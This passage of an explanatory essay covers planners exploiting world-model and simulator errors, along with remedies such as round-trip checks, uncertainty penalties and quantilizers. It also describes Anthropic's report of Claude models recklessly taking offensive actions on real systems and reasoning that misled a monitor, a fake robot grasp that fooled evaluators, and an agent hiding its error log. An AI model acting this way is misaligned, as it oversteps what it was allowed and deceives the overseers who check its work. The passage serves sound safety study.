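In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With the DINO-WM world model, CEM's success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through all 30 rounds of the standard search. With another model, LeWM, the success rate fell less, from 0.68 to 0.64 in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 in TwoRoom, another navigation task.

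To see why, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from a single round. In round 10 on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. In round 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error. This fits the optimizer's curse. Once the search has discarded the clearly bad plans, the remaining ones differ less in quality, so more of the choices depend on the model's errors.

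The study defines a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems where its plan works after an earlier round but its final plan fails. The table gives the rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. MPPI, another common planner, weights candidates by their predicted cost.

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
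|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
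| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The rate somewhat overstates how much a longer search hurts, because a problem counts as solved if any one of the 30 plans happens to work. On Cube, CEM found a working plan in at least one round for 76% of the problems, but no single round solved more than 68%. Still, in every case that Tian and colleagues could compare (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the final plan failed despite having a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that worked.

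### Why the model's predictions do not reveal bad plans

An obvious response is to look for signs that a plan is too good to be true. On problems that CEM had already solved, Tian and colleagues tested whether several measures could distinguish plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63.

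These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted endings look successful. Scores based on the planned actions did a little better on Wall, at up to 0.63, because bad plans there often used larger actions than any in the training data. But limiting actions to the range in the data only cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, and left the rate on Cube at 16%. On Cube, the model wrongly predicted the results of some sequences of ordinary actions.

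The problem on Wall came from the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model predicted only half the actual change in position. The usual accuracy tests did not reveal this error. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5%.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that ordinary accuracy tests can miss model errors that harm planning. The experimenters adjusted a model of a cart balancing a pole so that a planner using it would perform badly. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's fit to its validation data slightly improved.

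An overseer's judgment of a plan and its expected results has much the same weakness as these scores. If the agent chose the plan because its expected results look good to the overseer, the fact that they look good is weak evidence that the plan will work.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' own repair compares a plan with the model's prediction for it. They train a small network on recorded data to look at two successive states and infer the actions that led from one to the other. They then apply it to the predicted states. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the prediction doesn't fit the plan. The planner minimizes

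predicted cost + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r,

where r is the average squared mismatch, σ_c and σ_r are the spreads of the predicted cost and the mismatch among the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

These world models predict one state for every five actions. Many sets of five actions lead to the same state, so the check compares only the sum of the five actions. On Wall, the version that used sums had a success rate of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a version meant to recover each action separately.

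The check raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. For MPPI with JEPA-WM, it raised success on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94. Planning took 0.2% to 3.1% longer. The gains were smaller when the agent could stop and plan again. On Wall, where the standard procedure also stops each search after 10 rounds, CEM alone reached 0.88 with a second plan, and adding the check raised this to 0.89. An agent can recover from a bad plan by replanning only if the first attempt did nothing irreversible.

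The check gave no significant gain for planners with a low adversarial rate, and often lowered their success. On one version of PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. On Reacher, where joint torques don't simply add up, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. A longer search also seems to weaken the protection, since success on Wall with the check was 0.76 after 30 rounds but 0.65 after 60. Someone also has to execute a planner's plans on about 50 problems to learn whether it needs the check.

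A human version might show an engineer only the forecast river levels and ask what gate settings would produce them. A large difference between the engineer's answer and the planned settings would be a warning. Nobody seems to have tested this on people, and it would miss a false belief that the engineer and the overseer share. It also depends on the engineer having learned from real floods, as the network learned from real images.

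### Earlier cases of model exploitation

Researchers knew about the problem long before they had a settled name for it. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Jeff Schneider used "exploit" in this sense in a 1996 paper on control, and later researchers wrote of "model bias" and "compounding error". "Model exploitation" became standard after Ha and Schmidhuber published a vivid example in 2018.

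In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. They then trained an agent entirely inside this imitation. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the agent could also move in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither trick worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent had access to the network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

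Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable by raising its "temperature", which controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player survived 210 steps in the real game, longer than agents trained at the two lowest temperatures. The disappearing fireballs are a better example of exploitation than the top row, where the temperature was 0.10. At that temperature the imitation monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had no danger to learn about and no trick to find.

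Choosing the temperature that scored highest in the imitation would have led to the worst result in the real game, and finding the best one took trials in the real game. An overseer could similarly imagine more ways for a plan to go wrong than seem likely, which might help against tricks that depend on everything going as predicted. But an overseer can't run a series of harmless trials to find out how much extra doubt to add.

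### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the underlying problem as a shift in data. A model learns from situations that occurred during data collection, but a planner uses it to predict the situations that a new policy would bring about. If one could identify the situations where the model's predictions were unreliable, one could keep the planner away from them.

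Developers often train several models on the same data with different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce. A planner can then subtract a penalty for this disagreement from the average predicted value.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses an ensemble of networks that each estimate the value q of an action. It measures uncertainty as the mean of these estimates times their standard deviation, and the planner subtracts 0.01 times this amount at each step. Multiplying by the mean adjusts the penalty to the scale of the task. But as written, the formula would turn the penalty into a bonus wherever the mean is negative, as it could be at a reservoir where floods count as −100.

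MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, apply the idea to agents that must learn from a fixed set of data. MOPO changes the predicted reward for action a in state s to

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the value that the model's error adds at that step, a policy's penalized value never exceeds its true value. A policy that still scores well must then really be good. MOReL uses a threshold. When the models disagree by more than a set amount, the imagined episode ends with a large penalty. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that such methods make an agent more reliable by confining it to what the data already covers, which gives up part of the reason for having a world model.

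The guarantee also depends on uncertainty estimates that are hard to get. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call accurate estimates "particularly challenging" for neural networks. When they can't get accurate estimates, they keep the planner close to the data that the model learned from. The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction if they learned from the same faulty data, and a penalty on disagreement then misses the error. When Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors, the success rate on Wall was 0.61, better than with CEM alone but well below the rate with the round-trip check. The faulty position records may partly explain this result.

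The counterpart for human oversight is a panel of reviewers. Suppose five people score plan B and only one of them knows the true flood risk. The other four give it 4.9, and the one who knows gives it −5. The average is 2.92, which puts plan B behind plan A's 3.9, and the standard deviation of about 4 is a clear warning. If all five took the 0.1% risk from the same report, they would agree on 4.9 and approve the plan. A panel therefore helps only to the extent that its members use different sources of information.

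A single overseer could apply MOPO's rule by subtracting a penalty for doubt from their estimate of each plan's value. If plan A had no penalty, a penalty of more than 1 on plan B would rank it below plan A, even though the overseer overestimates plan B by 9.9. But the misinformed overseer has no doubt, so their penalty is 0. MOReL's rule may suit people better, because they only have to reject plans that are too unlike anything they know, without putting a number on their uncertainty. However, the rule blocks good plans that are merely new and misses harmful ones that look familiar.

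### Short rollouts

Another approach is to limit how far ahead the model predicts. MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and records the states it visits.
2. It trains an ensemble of models on these records.
3. It picks recorded states and imagines what would happen over the next k steps from each one.
4. It improves its policy using the imagined steps, then returns to the real environment.

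Each imagined sequence begins in a real state, so errors can build up for only k steps. With a model error of 0.01, the calculation behind the safe horizon guarantees 95% overlap between forecast and reality after 5 steps, but only 37% after 100.

However, a serious error can arise within a few steps. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, search found bad plans even though each plan covered only five predicted states. Ibarz and colleagues note that a robot's predicted and real movements can diverge quickly after the robot touches something, even when the error in each step is small.

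MBPO also relies on collecting new data from the real environment. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) runs MBPO without that step, on a small example where actions range from −1 to 1 but the fixed data covers only −0.3 to 0.3. MBPO overestimated the value of actions outside the covered range and settled on an action close to 1, while the best action within the data was about 0.3.

An overseer can copy this approach by approving a few steps at a time and checking the real situation before approving more. Staged approval limits how far forecasts can drift and requires no estimate of the overseer's uncertainty. But it offers little protection when a single step does the damage, or when the harm appears long after the steps that caused it. If plan B begins with an irreversible change to the dam, the overseer still has to judge that change from a forecast.

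### New data from where the model failed

The most direct way to fix a model's errors is to let them cause failures and train the model on the results. Ibarz and colleagues describe a cycle of collecting data, training the model, using it to choose actions, and adding the outcomes to the data. When the planner exploits an error, the real outcome shows what the model should have predicted. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* treats this as the usual way such errors get corrected.

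*Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a setting where the repair is harder. In a hierarchical system, a high-level agent chooses abstract actions and lower levels carry them out. The high-level model learns from abstract actions that the system derives from recorded behaviour. The agent can propose abstract actions that are missing from this training data, and the designers cannot easily add them because they don't directly control how the system derives abstract actions.

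Even where the cycle works, it corrects only errors that someone has already run into. After each correction, the search moves on to whatever else the model overrates. An overseer who misjudges twenty unrelated kinds of plan may need twenty failures to learn about all of them.

Learning from failures after they happen is acceptable when a robot arm drops a block, but not when the failure is a flood. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and dragged the person as it drove on. Nobody would deliberately cause more such accidents to collect data. An overseer can still learn from small reversible trials, near misses and accidents elsewhere, but these show only part of what a full-scale failure would look like. Some harms are also hard to notice even after they happen, so the overseer may not learn from them.

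### Repairing the model from preferences

RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues' method from July 2026, tries to correct a model without running the risky action. As described earlier, it finds transitions where the model is uncertain and asks which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. To learn from the answers, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step of a sequence. Calling these totals ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, it sets the probability that a person will find the first sequence more realistic at

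1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)),

and adjusts the model so that the answers it received become more probable.

Suppose a robot drives into a wall, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the robot passing through and 0.1 to it stopping. When a person compares these two single steps, the formula predicts they will call stopping more realistic only 10% of the time. If people keep choosing stopping, training moves probability from passing through to stopping.

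Each answer carries little information. When the researchers trained models from scratch this way, they used about a million comparisons to reach errors comparable to or lower than those of models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. The choice of questions also matters. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons from randomly chosen places raised the error of an already trained model from 0.038 to 0.043. The same number from uncertain places reduced it to 0.026.

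When real people give the answers, the method relies on their ability to spot obvious impossibilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues explicitly exclude subtler things such as fluid dynamics, which would rule out the reservoir case, where the mistake is about how quickly water rises.

The method becomes circular when the flawed model is the overseer's own, because the overseer also supplies the corrections. An overseer who believes the flood risk is 0.1% would mark the realistic forecast as unrealistic. Someone who knows more could correct the overseer, but only if someone first suspects that the overseer is wrong about floods.

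### Limiting the search itself

The remaining option is to accept that the model has errors and search less, most simply by stopping early. On Wall, CEM reached 0.56 when Tian and colleagues stopped it at the best round, compared with 0.39 when they let it finish. But they had to execute plans to identify that round.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the search in a way that gives a guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the highest-scoring tenth if q = 0.1), and draws one at random from that fraction.

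If the base distribution gives an action a probability p(a), the quantilizer gives it a probability of at most p(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the action would really cause, which is never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ p(a) c(a) / q.

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds however wrong the scores are, even if the most harmful actions score highest.

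In the earlier example, only one of the hundred reservoir plans is like B. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from B and nine plans like A, so it chooses B 10% of the time. Its average true value is 3.01, compared with 3.81 for a random choice from all hundred plans and −5 for an agent that maximizes the misinformed overseer's score. The quantilizer does worse than chance here because the overseer's scores contain no useful information about which plan is best.

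Quantilizers apply to human overseers better than the other repairs do, because their bound doesn't require calibrated uncertainty or a trial of the harmful action. It does require that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause harm under the true dynamics. If ordinary practice already carries a hidden risk, the quantilizer can multiply that risk by 1/q.

The bound is also weak for long tasks. If an agent makes a separate draw with q = 0.1 for each of six successive actions, a harmful sequence may become up to a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Drawing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but requires a base distribution over whole plans. If a useful plan appears only once in a million draws from that distribution, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find it reliably, which allows a millionfold increase in expected harm.

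## What agents do with the flaws of a simulator

A simulator is a world model in the form of a program. Engineers train robots in simulators because practice there is fast and cheap and doesn't break anything. They also test agents there before letting them act in the real world. An overseer who approves an agent based on its simulated results relies on the simulator's forecasts, including the wrong ones.

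Some simulators apply equations that people chose, and others are neural networks that learned from recordings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds rest on different assumptions. The makers of a physics simulator can often state the conditions under which it is valid, while a learned simulator's accuracy is limited by its data and its ability to generalize.

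### Free energy and perfect landings

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks by keeping the ones that moved best and copying them with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that some of his swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step, an approximation that is close for slow movements but not for fast ones.

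A textbook case shows how the error creates energy. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω is how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second, and Δt is the length of a step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy doubles in about 6,900 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, it doubles in 70. A real spring gains nothing. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they too got free energy from fast movements, and this helped them because he was selecting for speed.

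Nick Cheney and colleagues later bred soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, and these pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. Because a robot's design determined how accurately it was simulated, selecting for fast robots also selected for designs that were simulated inaccurately. An agent could similarly exploit an overseer who checks small proposals less carefully than large ones.

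In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A controller scored better if it put less force on the plane and pilot. Some controllers braked so violently that the force became too large a number for the program to store, and it rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore gave a perfect score to some of the most dangerous controllers.

### Hide-and-seek

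In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before the seekers could move.

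The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then riding the box to the fort. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move it along. Riding the box scored well because it brought the hiders into view. The hiders responded by locking every box. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at a corner.

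Nobody planned to use these agents in real rooms, so the simulator's rules were the true dynamics of the game. The error was in the researchers' world model, meaning their idea of what the simulator allowed.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed environments like this one from flawed objectives. Sims's first land creatures illustrate a flawed objective. He scored them on their average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved to be tall and fall over. A real tower would also fall, so the simulator predicted the motion correctly and the flaw was in how Sims scored it.

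Whether an exploit counts as a flaw in the environment or as reward hacking can depend on how researchers fix it. In one experiment with the game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought their battles well. The researchers changed the boundary rule, so Dharna and colleagues count the exploit as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers had penalized the takeovers instead, it would have counted as reward hacking.

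### The gap between simulation and reality

Roboticists call the mismatch between a simulator and the world the reality gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces it to missing physical effects, wrong parameter values and the division of time into steps. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, so a robot may learn motor commands that are too weak to move it in the real world. In one comparison, five physics engines predicted a robot's own movements accurately but did worse when it interacted dynamically with objects.

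Training in the real world avoids the simulator's errors, but the agent may still depend on peculiarities of the place where it trained. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, so it would presumably have failed in a room without them.

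### Noise and randomized worlds

An early remedy was to add noise to the simulation. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested this with a simulation of a small two-wheeled robot, based on measurements from the real one. Controllers evolved in the simulation to avoid obstacles and seek light behaved similarly on the real robot, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

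Noise helps because a controller that depends on a fine detail of the simulator will do well in one trial and badly in the next, so selection removes it. Jakobi proposed in 1997 that controllers that evolve to perform reliably under the right noise will transfer to reality however inaccurate the simulation is. Ha and Schmidhuber relied on a similar effect when they raised the temperature of their imitation of Doom, which made it more random. But if the noise is too strong, the agent learns nothing.

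Domain randomization varies the simulated world itself. At the start of each practice run, the program draws new values for parameters such as masses, friction and delays. If ξ stands for these parameters and J(θ, ξ) is the value of policy θ in the resulting world, training tries to maximize the average,

J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)].

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) tested policies trained in simulation on two real machines, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a moving cart that balances a pole. They ran each policy 40 times on the plate and 10 times on the cart. Policies trained in a single simulated world solved the task in that world but succeeded only twice on the real plate and never on the real cart. Policies trained in randomized worlds worked in most cases.

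### The bias from a finite number of worlds

An agent can practise in only so many worlds. Suppose it trains on n of them, ξ₁ to ξₙ, and finds the policy with the highest average value across them,

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

Muratore, Gienger and Peters define the simulation optimization bias as

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all policies. The left term is the score that the agent can expect to reach in its practice worlds, and the right term is the best average that any policy could achieve across the whole family of worlds. The bias is never negative, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

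For example, suppose that a valley drains either quickly or slowly, with equal probability. One rule for opening the gates earns 1 if it drains quickly and 0 if it drains slowly, and another rule earns the reverse. Each rule earns 0.5 on average. An agent that trains in one simulated valley picks whichever rule suits that valley and appears to earn 1, so the bias is 0.5. The bias falls to 0.25 if the agent trains in two simulated valleys, 0.19 with four and 0.04 with a hundred.

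Muratore and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. They train a candidate policy in some simulated worlds and several rival policies in new ones, then measure how much better the rivals do than the candidate in the rivals' worlds. If a cautious estimate of that advantage exceeds a set limit, they start again with more worlds.

### When the real world is not in the family

These calculations treat the real world as one more draw from the simulated family. Muratore, Gienger and Peters acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine. They found that all their policies had more trouble on the real cart than on the plate, and they suspect the cause was a badly worn plastic gear, which their simulator did not model.

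Suppose the misinformed overseer at the reservoir randomizes plan B's flood risk between 0.05% and 0.2%. Plan B then earns between 4.8 and 4.95 in every simulated world, always more than plan A's 3.9. With a million worlds the bias almost disappears, but plan B is still worth −5 in reality. Its success in so many worlds may even make the overseer more confident in it.

Including the true world in the family may not be enough either, because training maximizes the average across worlds. If the flood risk is the true 10% in five worlds out of a hundred and 0.1% in the rest, plan B averages 4.4 and still beats plan A. Plan A does better only if more than about one world in ten has the true risk. Training for the worst worlds instead would favour plan A, but in experiments by Muratore, Gienger and Peters, one such method did better in difficult worlds at the expense of doing worse in ordinary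 ones.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a more reassuring result for finite or smoothly varying families of simulated worlds. If the real world belongs to such a family, the total loss from using the randomized policy grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The policy can use what happens early on to identify which world it is in. However, the average loss per step over a long task can be small even if the policy causes one flood.

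### Fitting the simulator to real data

Engineers can also use real data to choose the family of worlds. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (2022) compares several ways to do this. SimOpt repeatedly adjusts the simulator's parameters to make its trajectories more like real ones. DROPO replays recorded actions in the simulator and looks for a range of parameters that would reproduce the recorded results.

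*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayRn, which uses a more direct measure, the policy's score on the real robot. BayRn trains a policy in one family of simulated worlds, runs it on the robot, and uses the score to choose the next family. This avoids spending effort on details that make predictions more accurate but don't affect the robot's success. But it requires running policies on the real robot before anyone knows whether they are safe.

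If the simulator's equations leave out an effect, such as the worn gear, no choice of parameters can represent it. The data may also miss the situations that matter most. For example, a reservoir simulator that perfectly matches data from twenty ordinary years can still be wrong about a flood.

### Learned simulators for testing robots

Many recent simulators generate video. They take an opening camera image and the robot's actions and produce a video of what should follow, and a person or another AI model then judges whether the robot succeeded. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six robot policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that a simulated ranking of eight policies closely matched a real-world leaderboard.

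A simulator can rank policies well and still predict single attempts unreliably, because many of its errors cancel out over a large number of trials. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best simulator tested predicted with 74% accuracy whether an attempt would succeed.

Simulated scores can correlate strongly with real ones and still be consistently biased. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the correlation was strong, but robots scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that two learned simulators made tasks easier than they really were. This bias doesn't change a ranking if it raises every policy's score equally, but it matters to an overseer deciding whether a robot is good enough to use.

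Some simulators favour certain policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a physics simulator as a stand-in for reality and found that the baseline video model showed robots completing grasps that had failed. Based on a line fitted to the baseline's results, the model would give a policy that always fails a score of about 9% success, and a policy that always succeeds a score of almost exactly 100%. The improved model cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

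*PrimeSim* (2026), which also used a physics simulator as its reference, found the opposite error in a rival video model. That model underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points and ranked several policies in the wrong order. The new simulator had an average error of 2.8 points and ranked all eight correctly.

These eight policies were fixed before the test, so they could not adapt to the simulator's mistakes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator which ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error. If a simulator falsely shows a robot grasping objects, a robot trained in it is rewarded for those grasps and may learn movements that succeed only in the generated video.

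Language models can also act as simulators for software agents by generating the text that a website or program would return. Testers can also build working replicas of computer systems and cut them off from the internet. The prediction that an agent's actions won't affect the outside world then depends on that isolation working.

### A test that was not a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The testers had given the models exercises against fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

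The testers mispredicted the effects of the models' actions because they were wrong about the current state of the test environment, like an overseer who doesn't know that a spillway gate has jammed. This was not model exploitation, because nobody had selected the models' actions for looking harmless to testers who believed the environment was isolated. Anthropic found that the models were pursuing the exercises they had been given and were not trying to evade oversight.

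The models' behaviour was still misaligned. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated three of the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September the company said it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless.

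Anthropic tested this by rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model kept taking offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped during the actual incident after it identified its target as real, but continued in most reruns.

One finding comes closer to exploitation, because the overseer's false belief would have come from the agent itself. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. But developers who trained a model to satisfy such a monitor could end up selecting for reasoning that misleads it.

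Checking the connection would have prevented these incidents, though noise and randomization would not have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the incidents from a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

Anthropic later built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

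## Human evaluators who misjudge what they see or what will follow

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. A program searched for the reward function that best explained the answers, and the robot practised until it scored well on that function. About 900 answers were enough to teach one robot a backflip. Another robot was supposed to grasp an object, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that it learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

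Sims's twitching swimmers would have looked wrong to anyone who watched them, but the robot hand fooled people who were watching it. They wanted a grasp and rewarded what they mistook for one, so the error was in their belief about what had happened rather than in their values. Once someone noticed the error, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

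Training on such comparisons, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a standard way to shape language models. When evaluators give this feedback, they use their world models to infer from limited evidence what the agent has done and to predict what will follow from it.

### What the feedback rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses evaluators who see only part of what happened. Let s be the full sequence of states that the agent passes through, G(s) its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability they give to each possible sequence s′ after seeing O(s). The value they place on what they see is the average

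G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

When evaluators compare two cases, they tend to pick the one with the higher G_obs, and they do so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats each judgement as being about what the agent really did, when it was about what the evaluator believed the agent did. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, and training favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the sequences that the policy produces.

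Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a fake one is worth 0, and the two look the same on video. If evaluators are 90% sure that such a video shows a real grasp, both receive a score of 0.9, and the robot gains nothing by learning the real grasp, which is harder.

The overestimation error E⁺ of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same thing in the other direction. Averaged over everything that a policy π does, they satisfy

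J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The paper's main theorem follows from this equation. Suppose that RLHF settles on a policy that is worse than the truly best one but looks better to the evaluator. This policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs than the best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The paper calls the greater overestimation deceptive inflation and the smaller underestimation overjustification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound: the net error in the worse policy's favour must be at least as large as the true value lost.

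Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive, because its definition refers only to these averages. Overjustification is less obviously a fault, since the evaluator ends up better informed. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser. The adviser learns more than they would from a 15-minute explanation, but there is no time left to plan what to do next.

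The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that evaluators calculate expected values, which real people don't. The paper argues that this second assumption is optimistic and that real evaluators would probably cause problems at least as bad.

### An agent that hides its error log

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer while the evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, and the user loses a further r because the agent hid the failure.

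A log that mentions only the driver can mean that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −4 − r. Let p be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when they see such a log. They then value the log at 1 − p(5 + r), and they value a log that shows a failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore scores better than admitting it whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, admitting the failure scores better only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals one.

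The table gives two cases with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%. In the second, it installs one time in ten and the suspicion is 90%.

| What the agent does after the driver | True value, case 1 | Evaluator's value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Evaluator's value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
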